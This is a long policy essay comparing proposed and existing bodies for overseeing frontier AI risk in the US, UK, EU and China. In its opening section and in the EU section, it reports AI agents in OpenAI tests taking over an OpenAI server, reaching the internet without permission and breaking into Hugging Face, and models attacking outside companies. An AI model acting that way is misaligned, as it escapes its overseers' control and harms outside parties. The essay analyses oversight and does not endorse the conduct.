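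The announced list does not clearly include the July 5 discovery, when agents had taken over one of OpenAI's own servers but had not yet harmed anyone else. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) offers a better trigger. It defines a control incident to include actions that "may or may not affect an external party", and a near miss as an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident. Michael could adopt both definitions without waiting for Congress, though companies could still decline.

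Emil Michael of the Pentagon has threatened to use executive tools, including export controls, against AI companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The threat is credible after the June controls on Anthropic. It may well lead companies to report incidents that would become public anyway. It is less likely to lead them to report near misses frankly, since a company could reasonably fear that the official reading the reports would use them against it.

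Aviation solved a similar problem in 1976. Pilots report near misses to NASA, which can't take away their licenses and removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports promptly. CAISI could collect similar reports from AI developers because it can't punish them, but it would need more staff to read the reports.

Confidentiality alone would not be enough. In June OpenAI's on-call staff saw what the agents were doing and decided the test could continue, so they would probably not have volunteered a report. A protocol would need to require a report after events that take little judgment to identify, such as any agent getting onto the internet without permission. With that rule, the government would have heard from OpenAI on or soon after May 26, more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

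## Bills and proposals to create or name a responsible agency

Emil Michael can ask developers for reports, but only Congress can create a lasting legal duty for developers to send them and choose an agency to act on them. Since 2023, members of Congress have proposed giving that job to Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA, an independent body or a new department. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

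### Four options side by side

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jerry Moran, Jack Reed and Angus King (two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent) outlined what the government should do about extreme AI risks before deciding who in government should do it. According to AGORA's copy of their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the rules would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations if they were general-purpose or meant for biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber work. A developer would have to notify the overseer before training such a model and get a license before releasing it. Licenses would be tiered, so a low-risk model could be released with open weights and a riskier one only to vetted customers.

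The senators then listed four possible overseers.

1. An interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies.
2. The Commerce Department, using NIST and the export-control bureau.
3. The Energy Department.
4. A new agency, because the risks "do not fit neatly within existing agency jurisdictions".

Any of the four would combine specialists on loan from other agencies with AI scientists and engineers. The senators left open the penalties, the budget and how to choose the overseer's head.

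### An independent licensing body

In September 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a licensing body outside the existing departments. Their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) would require a license for companies building advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get one, a company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report incidents. The body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share the power to enforce its rules.

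The framework was an outline that included no numerical trigger, fines, staff numbers or budget, and didn't say how the body's head would be chosen. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Two years later, the two senators introduced a testing bill that would give the work to the Department of Energy instead.

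The advocacy group ControlAI proposes setting up such a body as a commission like the SEC, with members split almost equally between the parties and a chair picked by the president. It advises against placing the body in the Defense Department or the intelligence community, because legal limits on how those agencies handle information about Americans would make it hard for them to deal with American companies. But a bipartisan commission may not stay bipartisan. President Trump fired both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025.

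The most far-reaching proposal is a September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), the department would approve advanced models before release and could order a dangerous system off the internet. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily halt some advanced development and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years. It remains in committee.

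### An office in Commerce

The 2024 framework became a bill that December, when its sponsors and Maggie Hassan introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill would have given the oversight role to the Department of Commerce. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and applied to any model above it that people in the United States could use.

A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office would design a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Developers would run the test themselves and send in the results before releasing a model. The office could take up to 90 days to review them, and could prohibit the release if the developer had not reduced the risks enough. The developer could then ask for a second review or appeal to the commerce secretary. Knowingly releasing a prohibited model would carry up to ten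 years in prison, and any violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day.

The president would appoint the office's head, an under secretary with national security experience, subject to Senate confirmation. Eight federal bodies, including the NSA and the Department of Health and Human Services, would each have to lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. The office could also hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service pay rules. The bill authorized $50 million, enough for about 200 people for one year at $250,000 each, although Congress would have had to appropriate the money separately.

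This office would have had all six elements of ownership for the risks it covered, but the bill's sponsors deliberately kept its scope narrow. The Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* describes a bill "exclusively" about those weapons and cyber threats, and the text would have barred the office from requiring tests for anything else, including loss of control. The bill expired when that Congress ended two weeks later.

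### A program in Energy

Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* covers a much longer list of dangers, including loss of control, AI systems that deceive their operators, threats to infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties and labor markets. Its definition of loss of control covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which, read literally, includes a chatbot that ignores a request to keep its answer short.

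Developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in an Energy Department testing program and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could release such a model without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The program would start within 90 days and end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, possibly including a new agency, so the program is partly a way to work out who should be responsible for the risk.

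The bill makes the energy secretary responsible but names no head for the program and provides no staff or money. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argues that compulsory disclosure backed by fines is regulation in practice, even though the department would have no formal power to regulate. MIRI, a research institute that worries about AI causing human extinction, welcomes the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) and finds only "a handful of small issues". The lack of money seems a large problem, given how much of the department's AI budget goes to research. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action since the Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced.

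### A legal footing for the testing center

Representative Jay Obernolte's H.R. 9363 would write the Commerce Department's testing center into law. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) keeps testing voluntary and denies the center "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The bill has no computing threshold or penalties, and the center would have 180 days to define which systems it covers.

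The commerce secretary would appoint the director and could hire up to 15 experts at salaries as high as the vice president's. The bill authorizes $20 million a year, twice the center's current budget but about a fifth of what Obernolte thinks it will eventually need. The center's legal basis would expire after five years.

Executive Order 14409 left the center out, but this bill would require the White House to include the center's director in any interagency process on AI policy. Another provision would prevent any government from using information a developer shares with the center to regulate that developer. This should encourage developers to be frank, but it would also keep regulators from using the center's evidence that a model is dangerous.

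The committee approved the bill on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger version, "CAISI+", that would lead on AI safety and coordinate the response to a crisis.

### A committee of agencies

When they wrote their 2024 bill, the four senators dropped the interagency option, which was modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). The Treasury chairs CFIUS, and eight other departments and White House offices are members. The committee has 45 days to review a foreign purchase and another 45 to investigate it, but only the president can block it.

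An AI committee modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) could start quickly because its member departments already exist. They would bring knowledge that a new office would have to build. But a department that feared blame could wait for another to object, and Congress would have trouble deciding whom to question after a failure. CFIUS reduces this problem because the Treasury runs the process and the president signs any order blocking a deal.

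| | Independent body, 2023 | Commerce office, 2024 | Energy program, 2025 | Testing center, 2026 | Interagency body, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | License and audit developers | Oversee weapons and cyber risks | Test for many dangers and advise Congress | Measure risks | Oversee weapons and cyber risks |
| Legal authority | Licenses | Can prohibit release | Can demand materials, and release is illegal without them | None over developers | Licenses |
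| Information | Registration, audits and incident reports | Test results before release | Code, data and weights on request | Whatever developers share | Notice before training |
| Expertise | Not specified | Staff on loan and 50 special hires | Not specified, but the laboratories are available | 15 special hires | Staff on loan and AI scientists |
| Money | Not specified | $50 million | None | $20 million a year | Not specified |
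| Answerability | No head specified | Senate-confirmed under secretary | Energy secretary | Director whom the commerce secretary appoints | No head specified |

### The bills of 2026

Obernolte also co-wrote a much stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act. He and Representative Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that they had published a discussion draft only seven weeks earlier.

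The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a proposal for a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Developers of models above 10^26 operations would have to report stolen weights and loss of control to the under secretary, even if no one was hurt. The largest developers would also have to hire verifiers licensed by the under secretary. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

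A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, which might prevent a repeat of the improvised export controls of June 2026.

The weak part of the FRONTIER Act is the office that would carry it out. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates the under secretary's post, which the commerce secretary would fill without Senate confirmation. The new official would have 180 days to write the main rules, with no authorized budget or special hiring power. The earlier draft gave most of this work to CAISI, with $100 million a year and higher pay for experts.

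Other bills would give similar powers to different agencies.

- The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the fine for defying an emergency order as up to $20 million a day. The bill excludes incidents during structured tests, so it would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in.
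- The American AI Security Act would require NSA review before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and that a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline.
- A Senate draft would also let Washington block unsafe models while overriding state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
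- The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board inside CISA to investigate major cyber and AI incidents. It could recommend changes but not enforce them, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

If Congress passed the first two of these bills and the FRONTIER Act as introduced, Commerce, Homeland Security and the NSA could all claim some authority over the same model. The FRONTIER Act's promise of a single decision-maker would then conflict with the other two laws.

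Some legislators want to strengthen existing agencies first. On October 13, Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Mike Rounds wrote to Jay Clayton and Michael Kratsios asking for "a coordinated national response". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI* lists their requests, including enough money and technical expertise for CAISSI. They also wanted CAISSI, the Energy Department and its laboratories to be able to test models independently, with help from qualified outside testers. These changes would add capacity but leave open who would act if a model did badly in testing.

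### What the companies want

Reuters reported in September that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* says the world needs "more than voluntary commitments" and calls for durable institutions that can adapt as the technology changes. It says a federal framework should cover the risks of cyberattack, weapons, loss of control and AI-driven AI research. OpenAI also wants "harmonized" law, and one national standard would be easier for it to follow than a different one in each state. The request may still be sincere, but the details of a bill would matter more to the company than the principle of national rules.

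The leaders of other developers have also said governments should have a role in supervising AI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much oversight they would accept.

### What the midterms change

Democrats won control of both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas from January. But every pending bill expires when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

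The new Democratic majorities are also too small to legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which would require four Republicans even if every Democrat agreed. President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, and overriding a veto would take the votes of about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A law that creates a strong agency therefore probably needs either his consent or a shock large enough to divide his party.

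Some Republicans may be willing to cooperate. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Ted Cruz, the outgoing chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk. But he opposes Senator John Hickenlooper's plan for a select committee on AI, which would take the subject away from existing committees.

The FRONTIER Act may also lose its Republican co-author, Obernolte. Trahan is reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

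### The case against a dedicated agency

A new agency would have to compete for scarce experts with CAISI, the NSA and companies that pay far more. But dividing the work among agencies makes the shortage worse, since four agencies that test the same model each need someone who understands viruses. A single agency would help only if it took over some of the existing work. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have set up a new office in the same department as CAISI without mentioning CAISI.

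Starting an agency also takes years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later, and the Senate didn't confirm a director until July 2013. Developers may release several generations of models in that time. Congress could shorten the wait by transferring CAISSI's staff and giving emergency powers to an official already in office, as the FRONTIER Act would with the commerce secretary. That would work well for emergencies, but less well for licensing, which can't begin until somebody has written the rules.

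Capture by the largest companies is harder to prevent. An agency that oversees a handful of developers would hear from them constantly, and its employees might hope to work for them later. Large firms can also afford rules that would ruin a smaller competitor. In response, the 2023 framework proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules, and the FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on the richest companies. But strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude some of the few people who know how to test these models, because many have worked for a developer. A better reply to the concern about capture is that the current system already depends on the companies, since they decide what government testers may see.

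Critics who fear slower innovation often point to nuclear power. *Radical Optionality* describes their argument that overregulation arguably deprived society of cheap, clean energy. Regulators are indeed biased toward caution, because the public blames them for accidents but rarely for inventions that never appear. The 2024 Commerce bill would limit the effect of this bias with a 90-day deadline and a right of appeal. Companies also face delays without such a statute, as Anthropic did under the June export controls.

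The argument about competition with China is strongest against a law that stops development, such as the Sanders and Casar bill. That bill would be risky without the international agreements its sponsors want, which would keep other countries from building what America bans. The argument is weaker against the 2024 bill, which would let a developer keep training and using a prohibited model internally. The developer would lose sales but keep its technical lead, and it would have to protect its weights, which would make Chinese theft harder. But allowing internal training and use leaves a serious gap, because an agent can escape before release.

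Finally, sector regulators know their own industries better than an AI agency would. They could keep regulating those industries while one agency oversees the AI laboratories. The 2024 bill would give the new office some of this knowledge by requiring agencies to lend it staff.

### A warning one week before release

Suppose the Commerce office and the Energy program both exist and have enough staff. On Monday, a developer finds that a model scheduled for release the following Monday can guide an amateur through growing a dangerous virus. The developer reports this the same day.

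The 2024 bill requires developers to send their test results to the Department of Commerce before release. The department's under secretary can then start a review, ask for more material and consult the Department of Health and Human Services.

But the bill doesn't require the developer to wait for the review to end. It makes release illegal only after the under secretary has prohibited it. The secretary of commerce could set a waiting period by regulation. Without one, the under secretary has seven days to complete a review that could normally take 90.

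She could probably manage it, because the developer's own results show the danger. If she acts by Sunday to prohibit the release, anyone who knowingly goes ahead with it risks prison. That threat matters more than the fine, since a company with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in about $14 million a day. If she misses the deadline and the developer publishes the weights, she can't get them back.

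**Energy.** The 2025 bill doesn't require a developer to report such a finding unprompted. Once the energy secretary hears of it, he can demand the model's weights the same day and have a laboratory test the model, using classified knowledge if necessary. Within a week, he would probably learn more than the Commerce office.

The secretary still couldn't prohibit the release based on the test results. The bill blocks only developers that fail to take part or to hand over what he requests, so a developer that cooperates fully can release the model on schedule. He might request more material than the developer could deliver by Monday, but he would then be using his power to gather information to stop a product.

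The FRONTIER Act would work better than either bill in that week's situation, because the commerce secretary could suspend the release on a preliminary finding, without advance notice if the danger was too close. He would first have to conclude that the model posed a foreseeable risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a model that could help someone poison ten people would not qualify.

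## How the United Kingdom, the European Union and China assign responsibility

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a developer withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, a power much like the one the FRONTIER Act would give the American commerce secretary. Britain has no such power, though its testers are more experienced than the Commission's. China can also take a chatbot off the market and has several leading developers of its own, but it wrote its rules for them mainly to control political content.

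### How Britain names a lead department

British governments try to choose a lead department for each serious national risk before an emergency happens. That department has to make sure plans exist for both the emergency and the recovery, according to the UK Government's *list of lead government departments responsibilities for planning response and recovery*. The lead can change between the two stages. In a serious flood, for example, the environment department leads the response and the housing department leads the recovery.

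In the UK, the lead department for a risk works out which other departments it needs, settles who does what and coordinates them. The UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* says that the lead department "does not take sole responsibility for a given risk". Because a minister runs the department and answers to Parliament, the practice deals fairly well with mandate and answerability, two of the six elements of ownership. It doesn't give the department any new legal power over the people who create the risk.

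The UK's official Covid-19 inquiry wanted the government to stop putting a lead department in charge of emergencies that affect the whole country at once. Ministers kept the practice but gave the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, a larger role in such crises, as Markson (2025) reports in *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office*. The Cabinet Office's handbook, *The Amber Book*, still builds the response to a crisis around a lead department.

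AI doesn't fit this practice easily. The government's 2023 National Risk Register listed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge, so departments had no worst-case scenario for it of the kind they use to plan for floods. In October 2026, after the break-ins by AI agents, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, the National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI would work out how to contain such incidents. The security minister would separately lead a program against cyberattacks, including those that use AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* names no lead among the three bodies.

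Under the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, British ministers have a power that American officials lack to make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or national security. They can use the regulations to ban activities or take over property, but the regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. Ministers could probably use them to make British data centers shut down a runaway model. However, no government has used this power, even during the pandemic, and the regulations wouldn't apply to servers abroad.

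### UK AISI and its access to models

Britain created UK AISI in 2023 and placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they told it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and not to work on bias or freedom of speech. The department's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the Home Office and the defense ministry's laboratory among the institute's partners. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. The government gave it £240 million that year, and its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*.

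Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and immediately broke up the science department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) reports that UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and responsibility for spreading AI through the public sector. According to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganize them at random. AI testing and AI promotion remain in the same department, as they were before the move.

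The institute has so far continued to warn about AI risks while working closer to the prime minister. On November 30, Burnham read a committee of MPs parts of a letter that UK AISI had just sent him. In the letter, the institute warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

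UK AISI's access to models is less secure than its place in government, because it tests them before release under voluntary agreements. For a time these agreements worked very well. In May 2026 UK AISI was the only European body that had tested Anthropic's Mythos directly. In August, Narayan told Reuters that the UK was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

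News reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. UK AISI wrote in a September letter that, according to Anthropic, no organization outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. On October 12, the British minister Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, but Narayan told reporters that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how long any arrangement would last (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

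This episode shows a weakness in voluntary testing that is mostly missing from the American debate: a developer may be willing to cooperate and still have to stop because its own government objects. A British law requiring access would have strengthened the institute's position, but it would also have left Anthropic facing contradictory demands from the British and American governments.

### Two committees want a regulator

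At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, and none deals only with AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. On September 14, 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is drawn from both houses of Parliament, concluded that none of them coordinated the others. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called for an AI law and a new regulator. The committee said that regulators could not test a system before release or stop a dangerous one, and that UK AISI had no statutory power, according to its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*.

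The Joint Committee on Human Rights' report is mostly about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions that AI systems make about them. The existing privacy regulator didn't think those problems were "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The regulator may be right about a company that scrapes personal data, which it can already investigate, but that view doesn't help with a model that escapes during training.

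Two months later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee addressed that danger in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It found ten gaps in British law, including the absence of any duty to report incidents or any power to stop a release. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee proposed dividing the work as follows.

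1. Ministers decide how much risk society should accept, and answer to Parliament for that decision.
2. UK AISI supplies the technical evidence.
3. A separate regulator enforces the limits. It could pause risky training, forbid a release or suspend a service.

Few proposals on either side of the Atlantic assign responsibility so clearly. Keeping UK AISI separate also preserves some of the trust companies have in a tester that can't punish them. But companies would know that the institute's findings could reach the regulator, so they might be less frank than they are now. Obernolte's bill for the American testing center protects that frankness but makes a bad result harder to act on. There may be no arrangement that fully avoids both problems.

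In early 2025 the UK government promised legislation to put binding rules on the most powerful models and give the institute a legal basis, according to Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It had done neither by December 2026. Its October plans included possible amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would require organizations to report serious AI incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", and that the duty to report might fall only on victims, such as hospitals.

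IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Burnham has since announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. A prime minister can settle disputes between departments, and MPs can question him in public, but he can't make an American developer hand over a model.

### What the European AI Office can demand

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the job of supervising the developers of general-purpose models. National authorities enforce most of the rules on particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications.

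The Act puts extra duties on models with *systemic risk*, meaning that their capabilities are advanced enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. By the usual estimate, a model with 2 × 10^11 active parameters and 10^13 training tokens crosses the line:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

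DeepSeek's V3 used about a third of the threshold amount, so the presumption would not cover it. But the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its scientific panel of 60 experts, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model isn't dangerous. The threshold therefore mainly determines which developers must notify the Commission, and they have two weeks to do so.

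The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties still apply if the developer publishes the weights, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, fills in the details. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral have signed it, while Meta refused. The code requires signatories to examine four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories must also file a first report within two days if their model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights,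 and ten days for a death.

The Commission can enforce the Act in stages.

1. It requests information, and can fine a company that gives a misleading answer.
2. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The developer has to give them access.
3. It can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

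Three percent is the higher figure for any company with annual turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The EU's AI Act doesn't require developers to get a license before releasing a model. If a developer told the European Commission that a model due for release in a week could help an amateur grow a virus, officials would have to gather evidence and hear the company's side before ordering anything. The developer would break the law if it released the model without reducing the risk, but people might already be using the model by the time the Commission ordered its withdrawal.

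### The first information requests

The Commission used the first of these powers within a month of getting it. In late August 2026 it sent two sets of questions to developers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq does not give the number of companies that received the safety questions, though news reports often combine the two sets and describe more than 30 companies answering questions about dangerous models.

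The Commission didn't at first name the companies it had asked for information. cash.ch's later article *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identifies OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had attacked outside companies during tests. Arab 48 reports that some of the requests went to Chinese companies. By mid-October the Commission was reviewing the answers and had announced no violations or fines.

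The European Commission gained its legal powers before it had the means to use them fully. By May 2026, it had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access to Mythos, which the US and UK governments were already studying. OpenAI had offered access to its own cyber model, but the Commission had not decided which officials would use it, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes. The Commission has since begun building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, many of them working on other subjects, so it will probably need outside experts for the harder evaluations.

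The Commission answers to the European Parliament, which can dismiss all the commissioners by a two-thirds vote but can't remove just one. Companies can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. If the AI Office missed a dangerous model, the commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, would have to explain why, and she couldn't claim, as most American officials could, that the task was someone else's.

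### What the exclusion of national security leaves out

The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, so the AI Act exempts AI systems that are only for military, defense or national security purposes. A commercial model must comply even if an army also buys it.

The Commission's bigger problem is that it has no intelligence service or weapons laboratory. If the AI Office wanted to know whether a model's answer about a nuclear device was dangerously accurate, it would need experts who work for the French government, and France would decide whether to help and how much to reveal. France also has its own AI evaluation institute, under the prime minister's national security office. If Chinese or Russian spies stole a model's weights from a European data center, the AI Office could ask whether the developer had protected them properly, but national agencies would look for the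 spies.

National governments are also mainly responsible for handling emergencies. EU countries have networks for sharing information about large cyberattacks, but police and security services in each country would have to shut down any servers involved. The Commission could remove a model from sale in all 27 countries with one decision, but that would do little to stop copies already running without permission.

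### How China divides the work

China has more bodies involved in AI than Britain or the EU, but the Cyberspace Administration of China clearly leads on public chatbots. It is both a government regulator and the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace that President Xi Jinping chairs, so it can get cooperation from ministries that might ignore an ordinary regulator.

| Body | Main work on AI |
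|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Approves public AI services and controls online content |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy, technical standards and testing through its research academy |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning, including the spread of AI through the economy |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding and ethics reviews |
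| Ministry of Public Security | Cybercrime and the protection of networks |
| Ministry of State Security | Foreign spying and theft of technology |

Seven Chinese government bodies issued the rules for generative AI that took effect in August 2023. Before a company can offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion, it must assess the chatbot and file the results with the provincial cyberspace office, which passes them on to the national regulator in Beijing. The process is called filing, but it works much like licensing because the regulator can refuse. By March 2025 the regulator had accepted 346 services.

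The company runs the tests itself or hires someone to run them. A 2024 technical standard, which later became a national one, lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values" and also including discrimination and violations of trade secrets and personal rights. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions. It must also keep a list of questions that the model should refuse, draw at least 300 at random and show that the model refuses 95 percent of those.

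A model can pass that test while answering 15 of the 300 forbidden questions. This may be acceptable to a censor, who can delete the occasional bad answer later, but it would be a poor standard for questions about weapons, because an attacker needs only one useful answer and can ask repeatedly.

### Whether frontier dangers have an owner in China

Chinese officials know about the other dangers. The 2024 standard urged caution about AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and mentioned biological and chemical weapons, but set no test for any of these. In September 2025 a body under the Cyberspace Administration published a second version of a national AI safety framework, which discusses loss of control and the spread of weapons knowledge at greater length. Companies don't have to follow the framework.

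In February 2025 China's Communist Party and government named AI security among the risks in a new national emergency plan. Two months later Xi Jinping called for systems to monitor AI, warn of its risks and respond to emergencies. The plan doesn't appear to settle which ministry would take charge of a runaway model. If the model broke into a network, cyber rules would apply. Since November 2025 these have required operators of critical infrastructure to report a fairly serious incident within an hour, and most other companies within four hours. Those deadlines are much shorter than any in the United States or the European Union. But the rules cover harm to networks and data, so they wouldn't require a laboratory to report that its model could design a pathogen.

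China's counterpart to UK AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts launched in February 2025. It is a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and research groups, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its members test models and meet foreign scientists, but the association has no authority over developers and, unlike UK AISI, no central testing staff. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance that an academy under the industry ministry helps to run.

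On January 1, 2026, an amendment brought AI into China's Cybersecurity Law, one of the country's main national security laws. The amendment commits the state to monitoring and assessing AI's risks and supervising its safety, but doesn't name an agency to do this for frontier models.

No public body in China is therefore clearly responsible for the dangers of frontier AI. The Cyberspace Administration comes closest, because it already has the power, the contacts and a filing process, to which it could add questions about viruses or tests of how agents behave. That would be a smaller step than creating a licensing body would be for Congress. But the filing rules exempt research and products that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so they don't cover training or internal tests. They also don't clearly cover model weights that a company publishes for use abroad, which matters because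 Chinese developers publish many of them.

A Chinese Communist Party body may have quietly taken on responsibility for the risks of advanced AI. Outsiders would have trouble finding out, because officials answer to the party leadership and seldom explain failures in public. The leadership could almost certainly stop a Chinese developer within hours, whatever the written rules allowed. But it would first have to learn of the problem, and officials who fear punishment for bad news have a reason to delay reporting it.

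### The three systems side by side

| Question | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | UK AISI, if the developer agrees | Developers must, and the AI Office can check | Developers, mainly for forbidden content |
| Who can compel | Nobody, for frontier models in general | The Commission, through the AI Office | The Cyberspace Administration and other ministries |
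| Who responds in an emergency | Three bodies are preparing a plan, and the Cabinet Office leads in the largest crises | Mostly the member states | The Cyberspace Administration for cyber incidents, the police for crime, and the central leadership for a national crisis |
| Who answers to whom | Ministers to Parliament | The Commission to the European Parliament and the courts | Officials to the party leadership |
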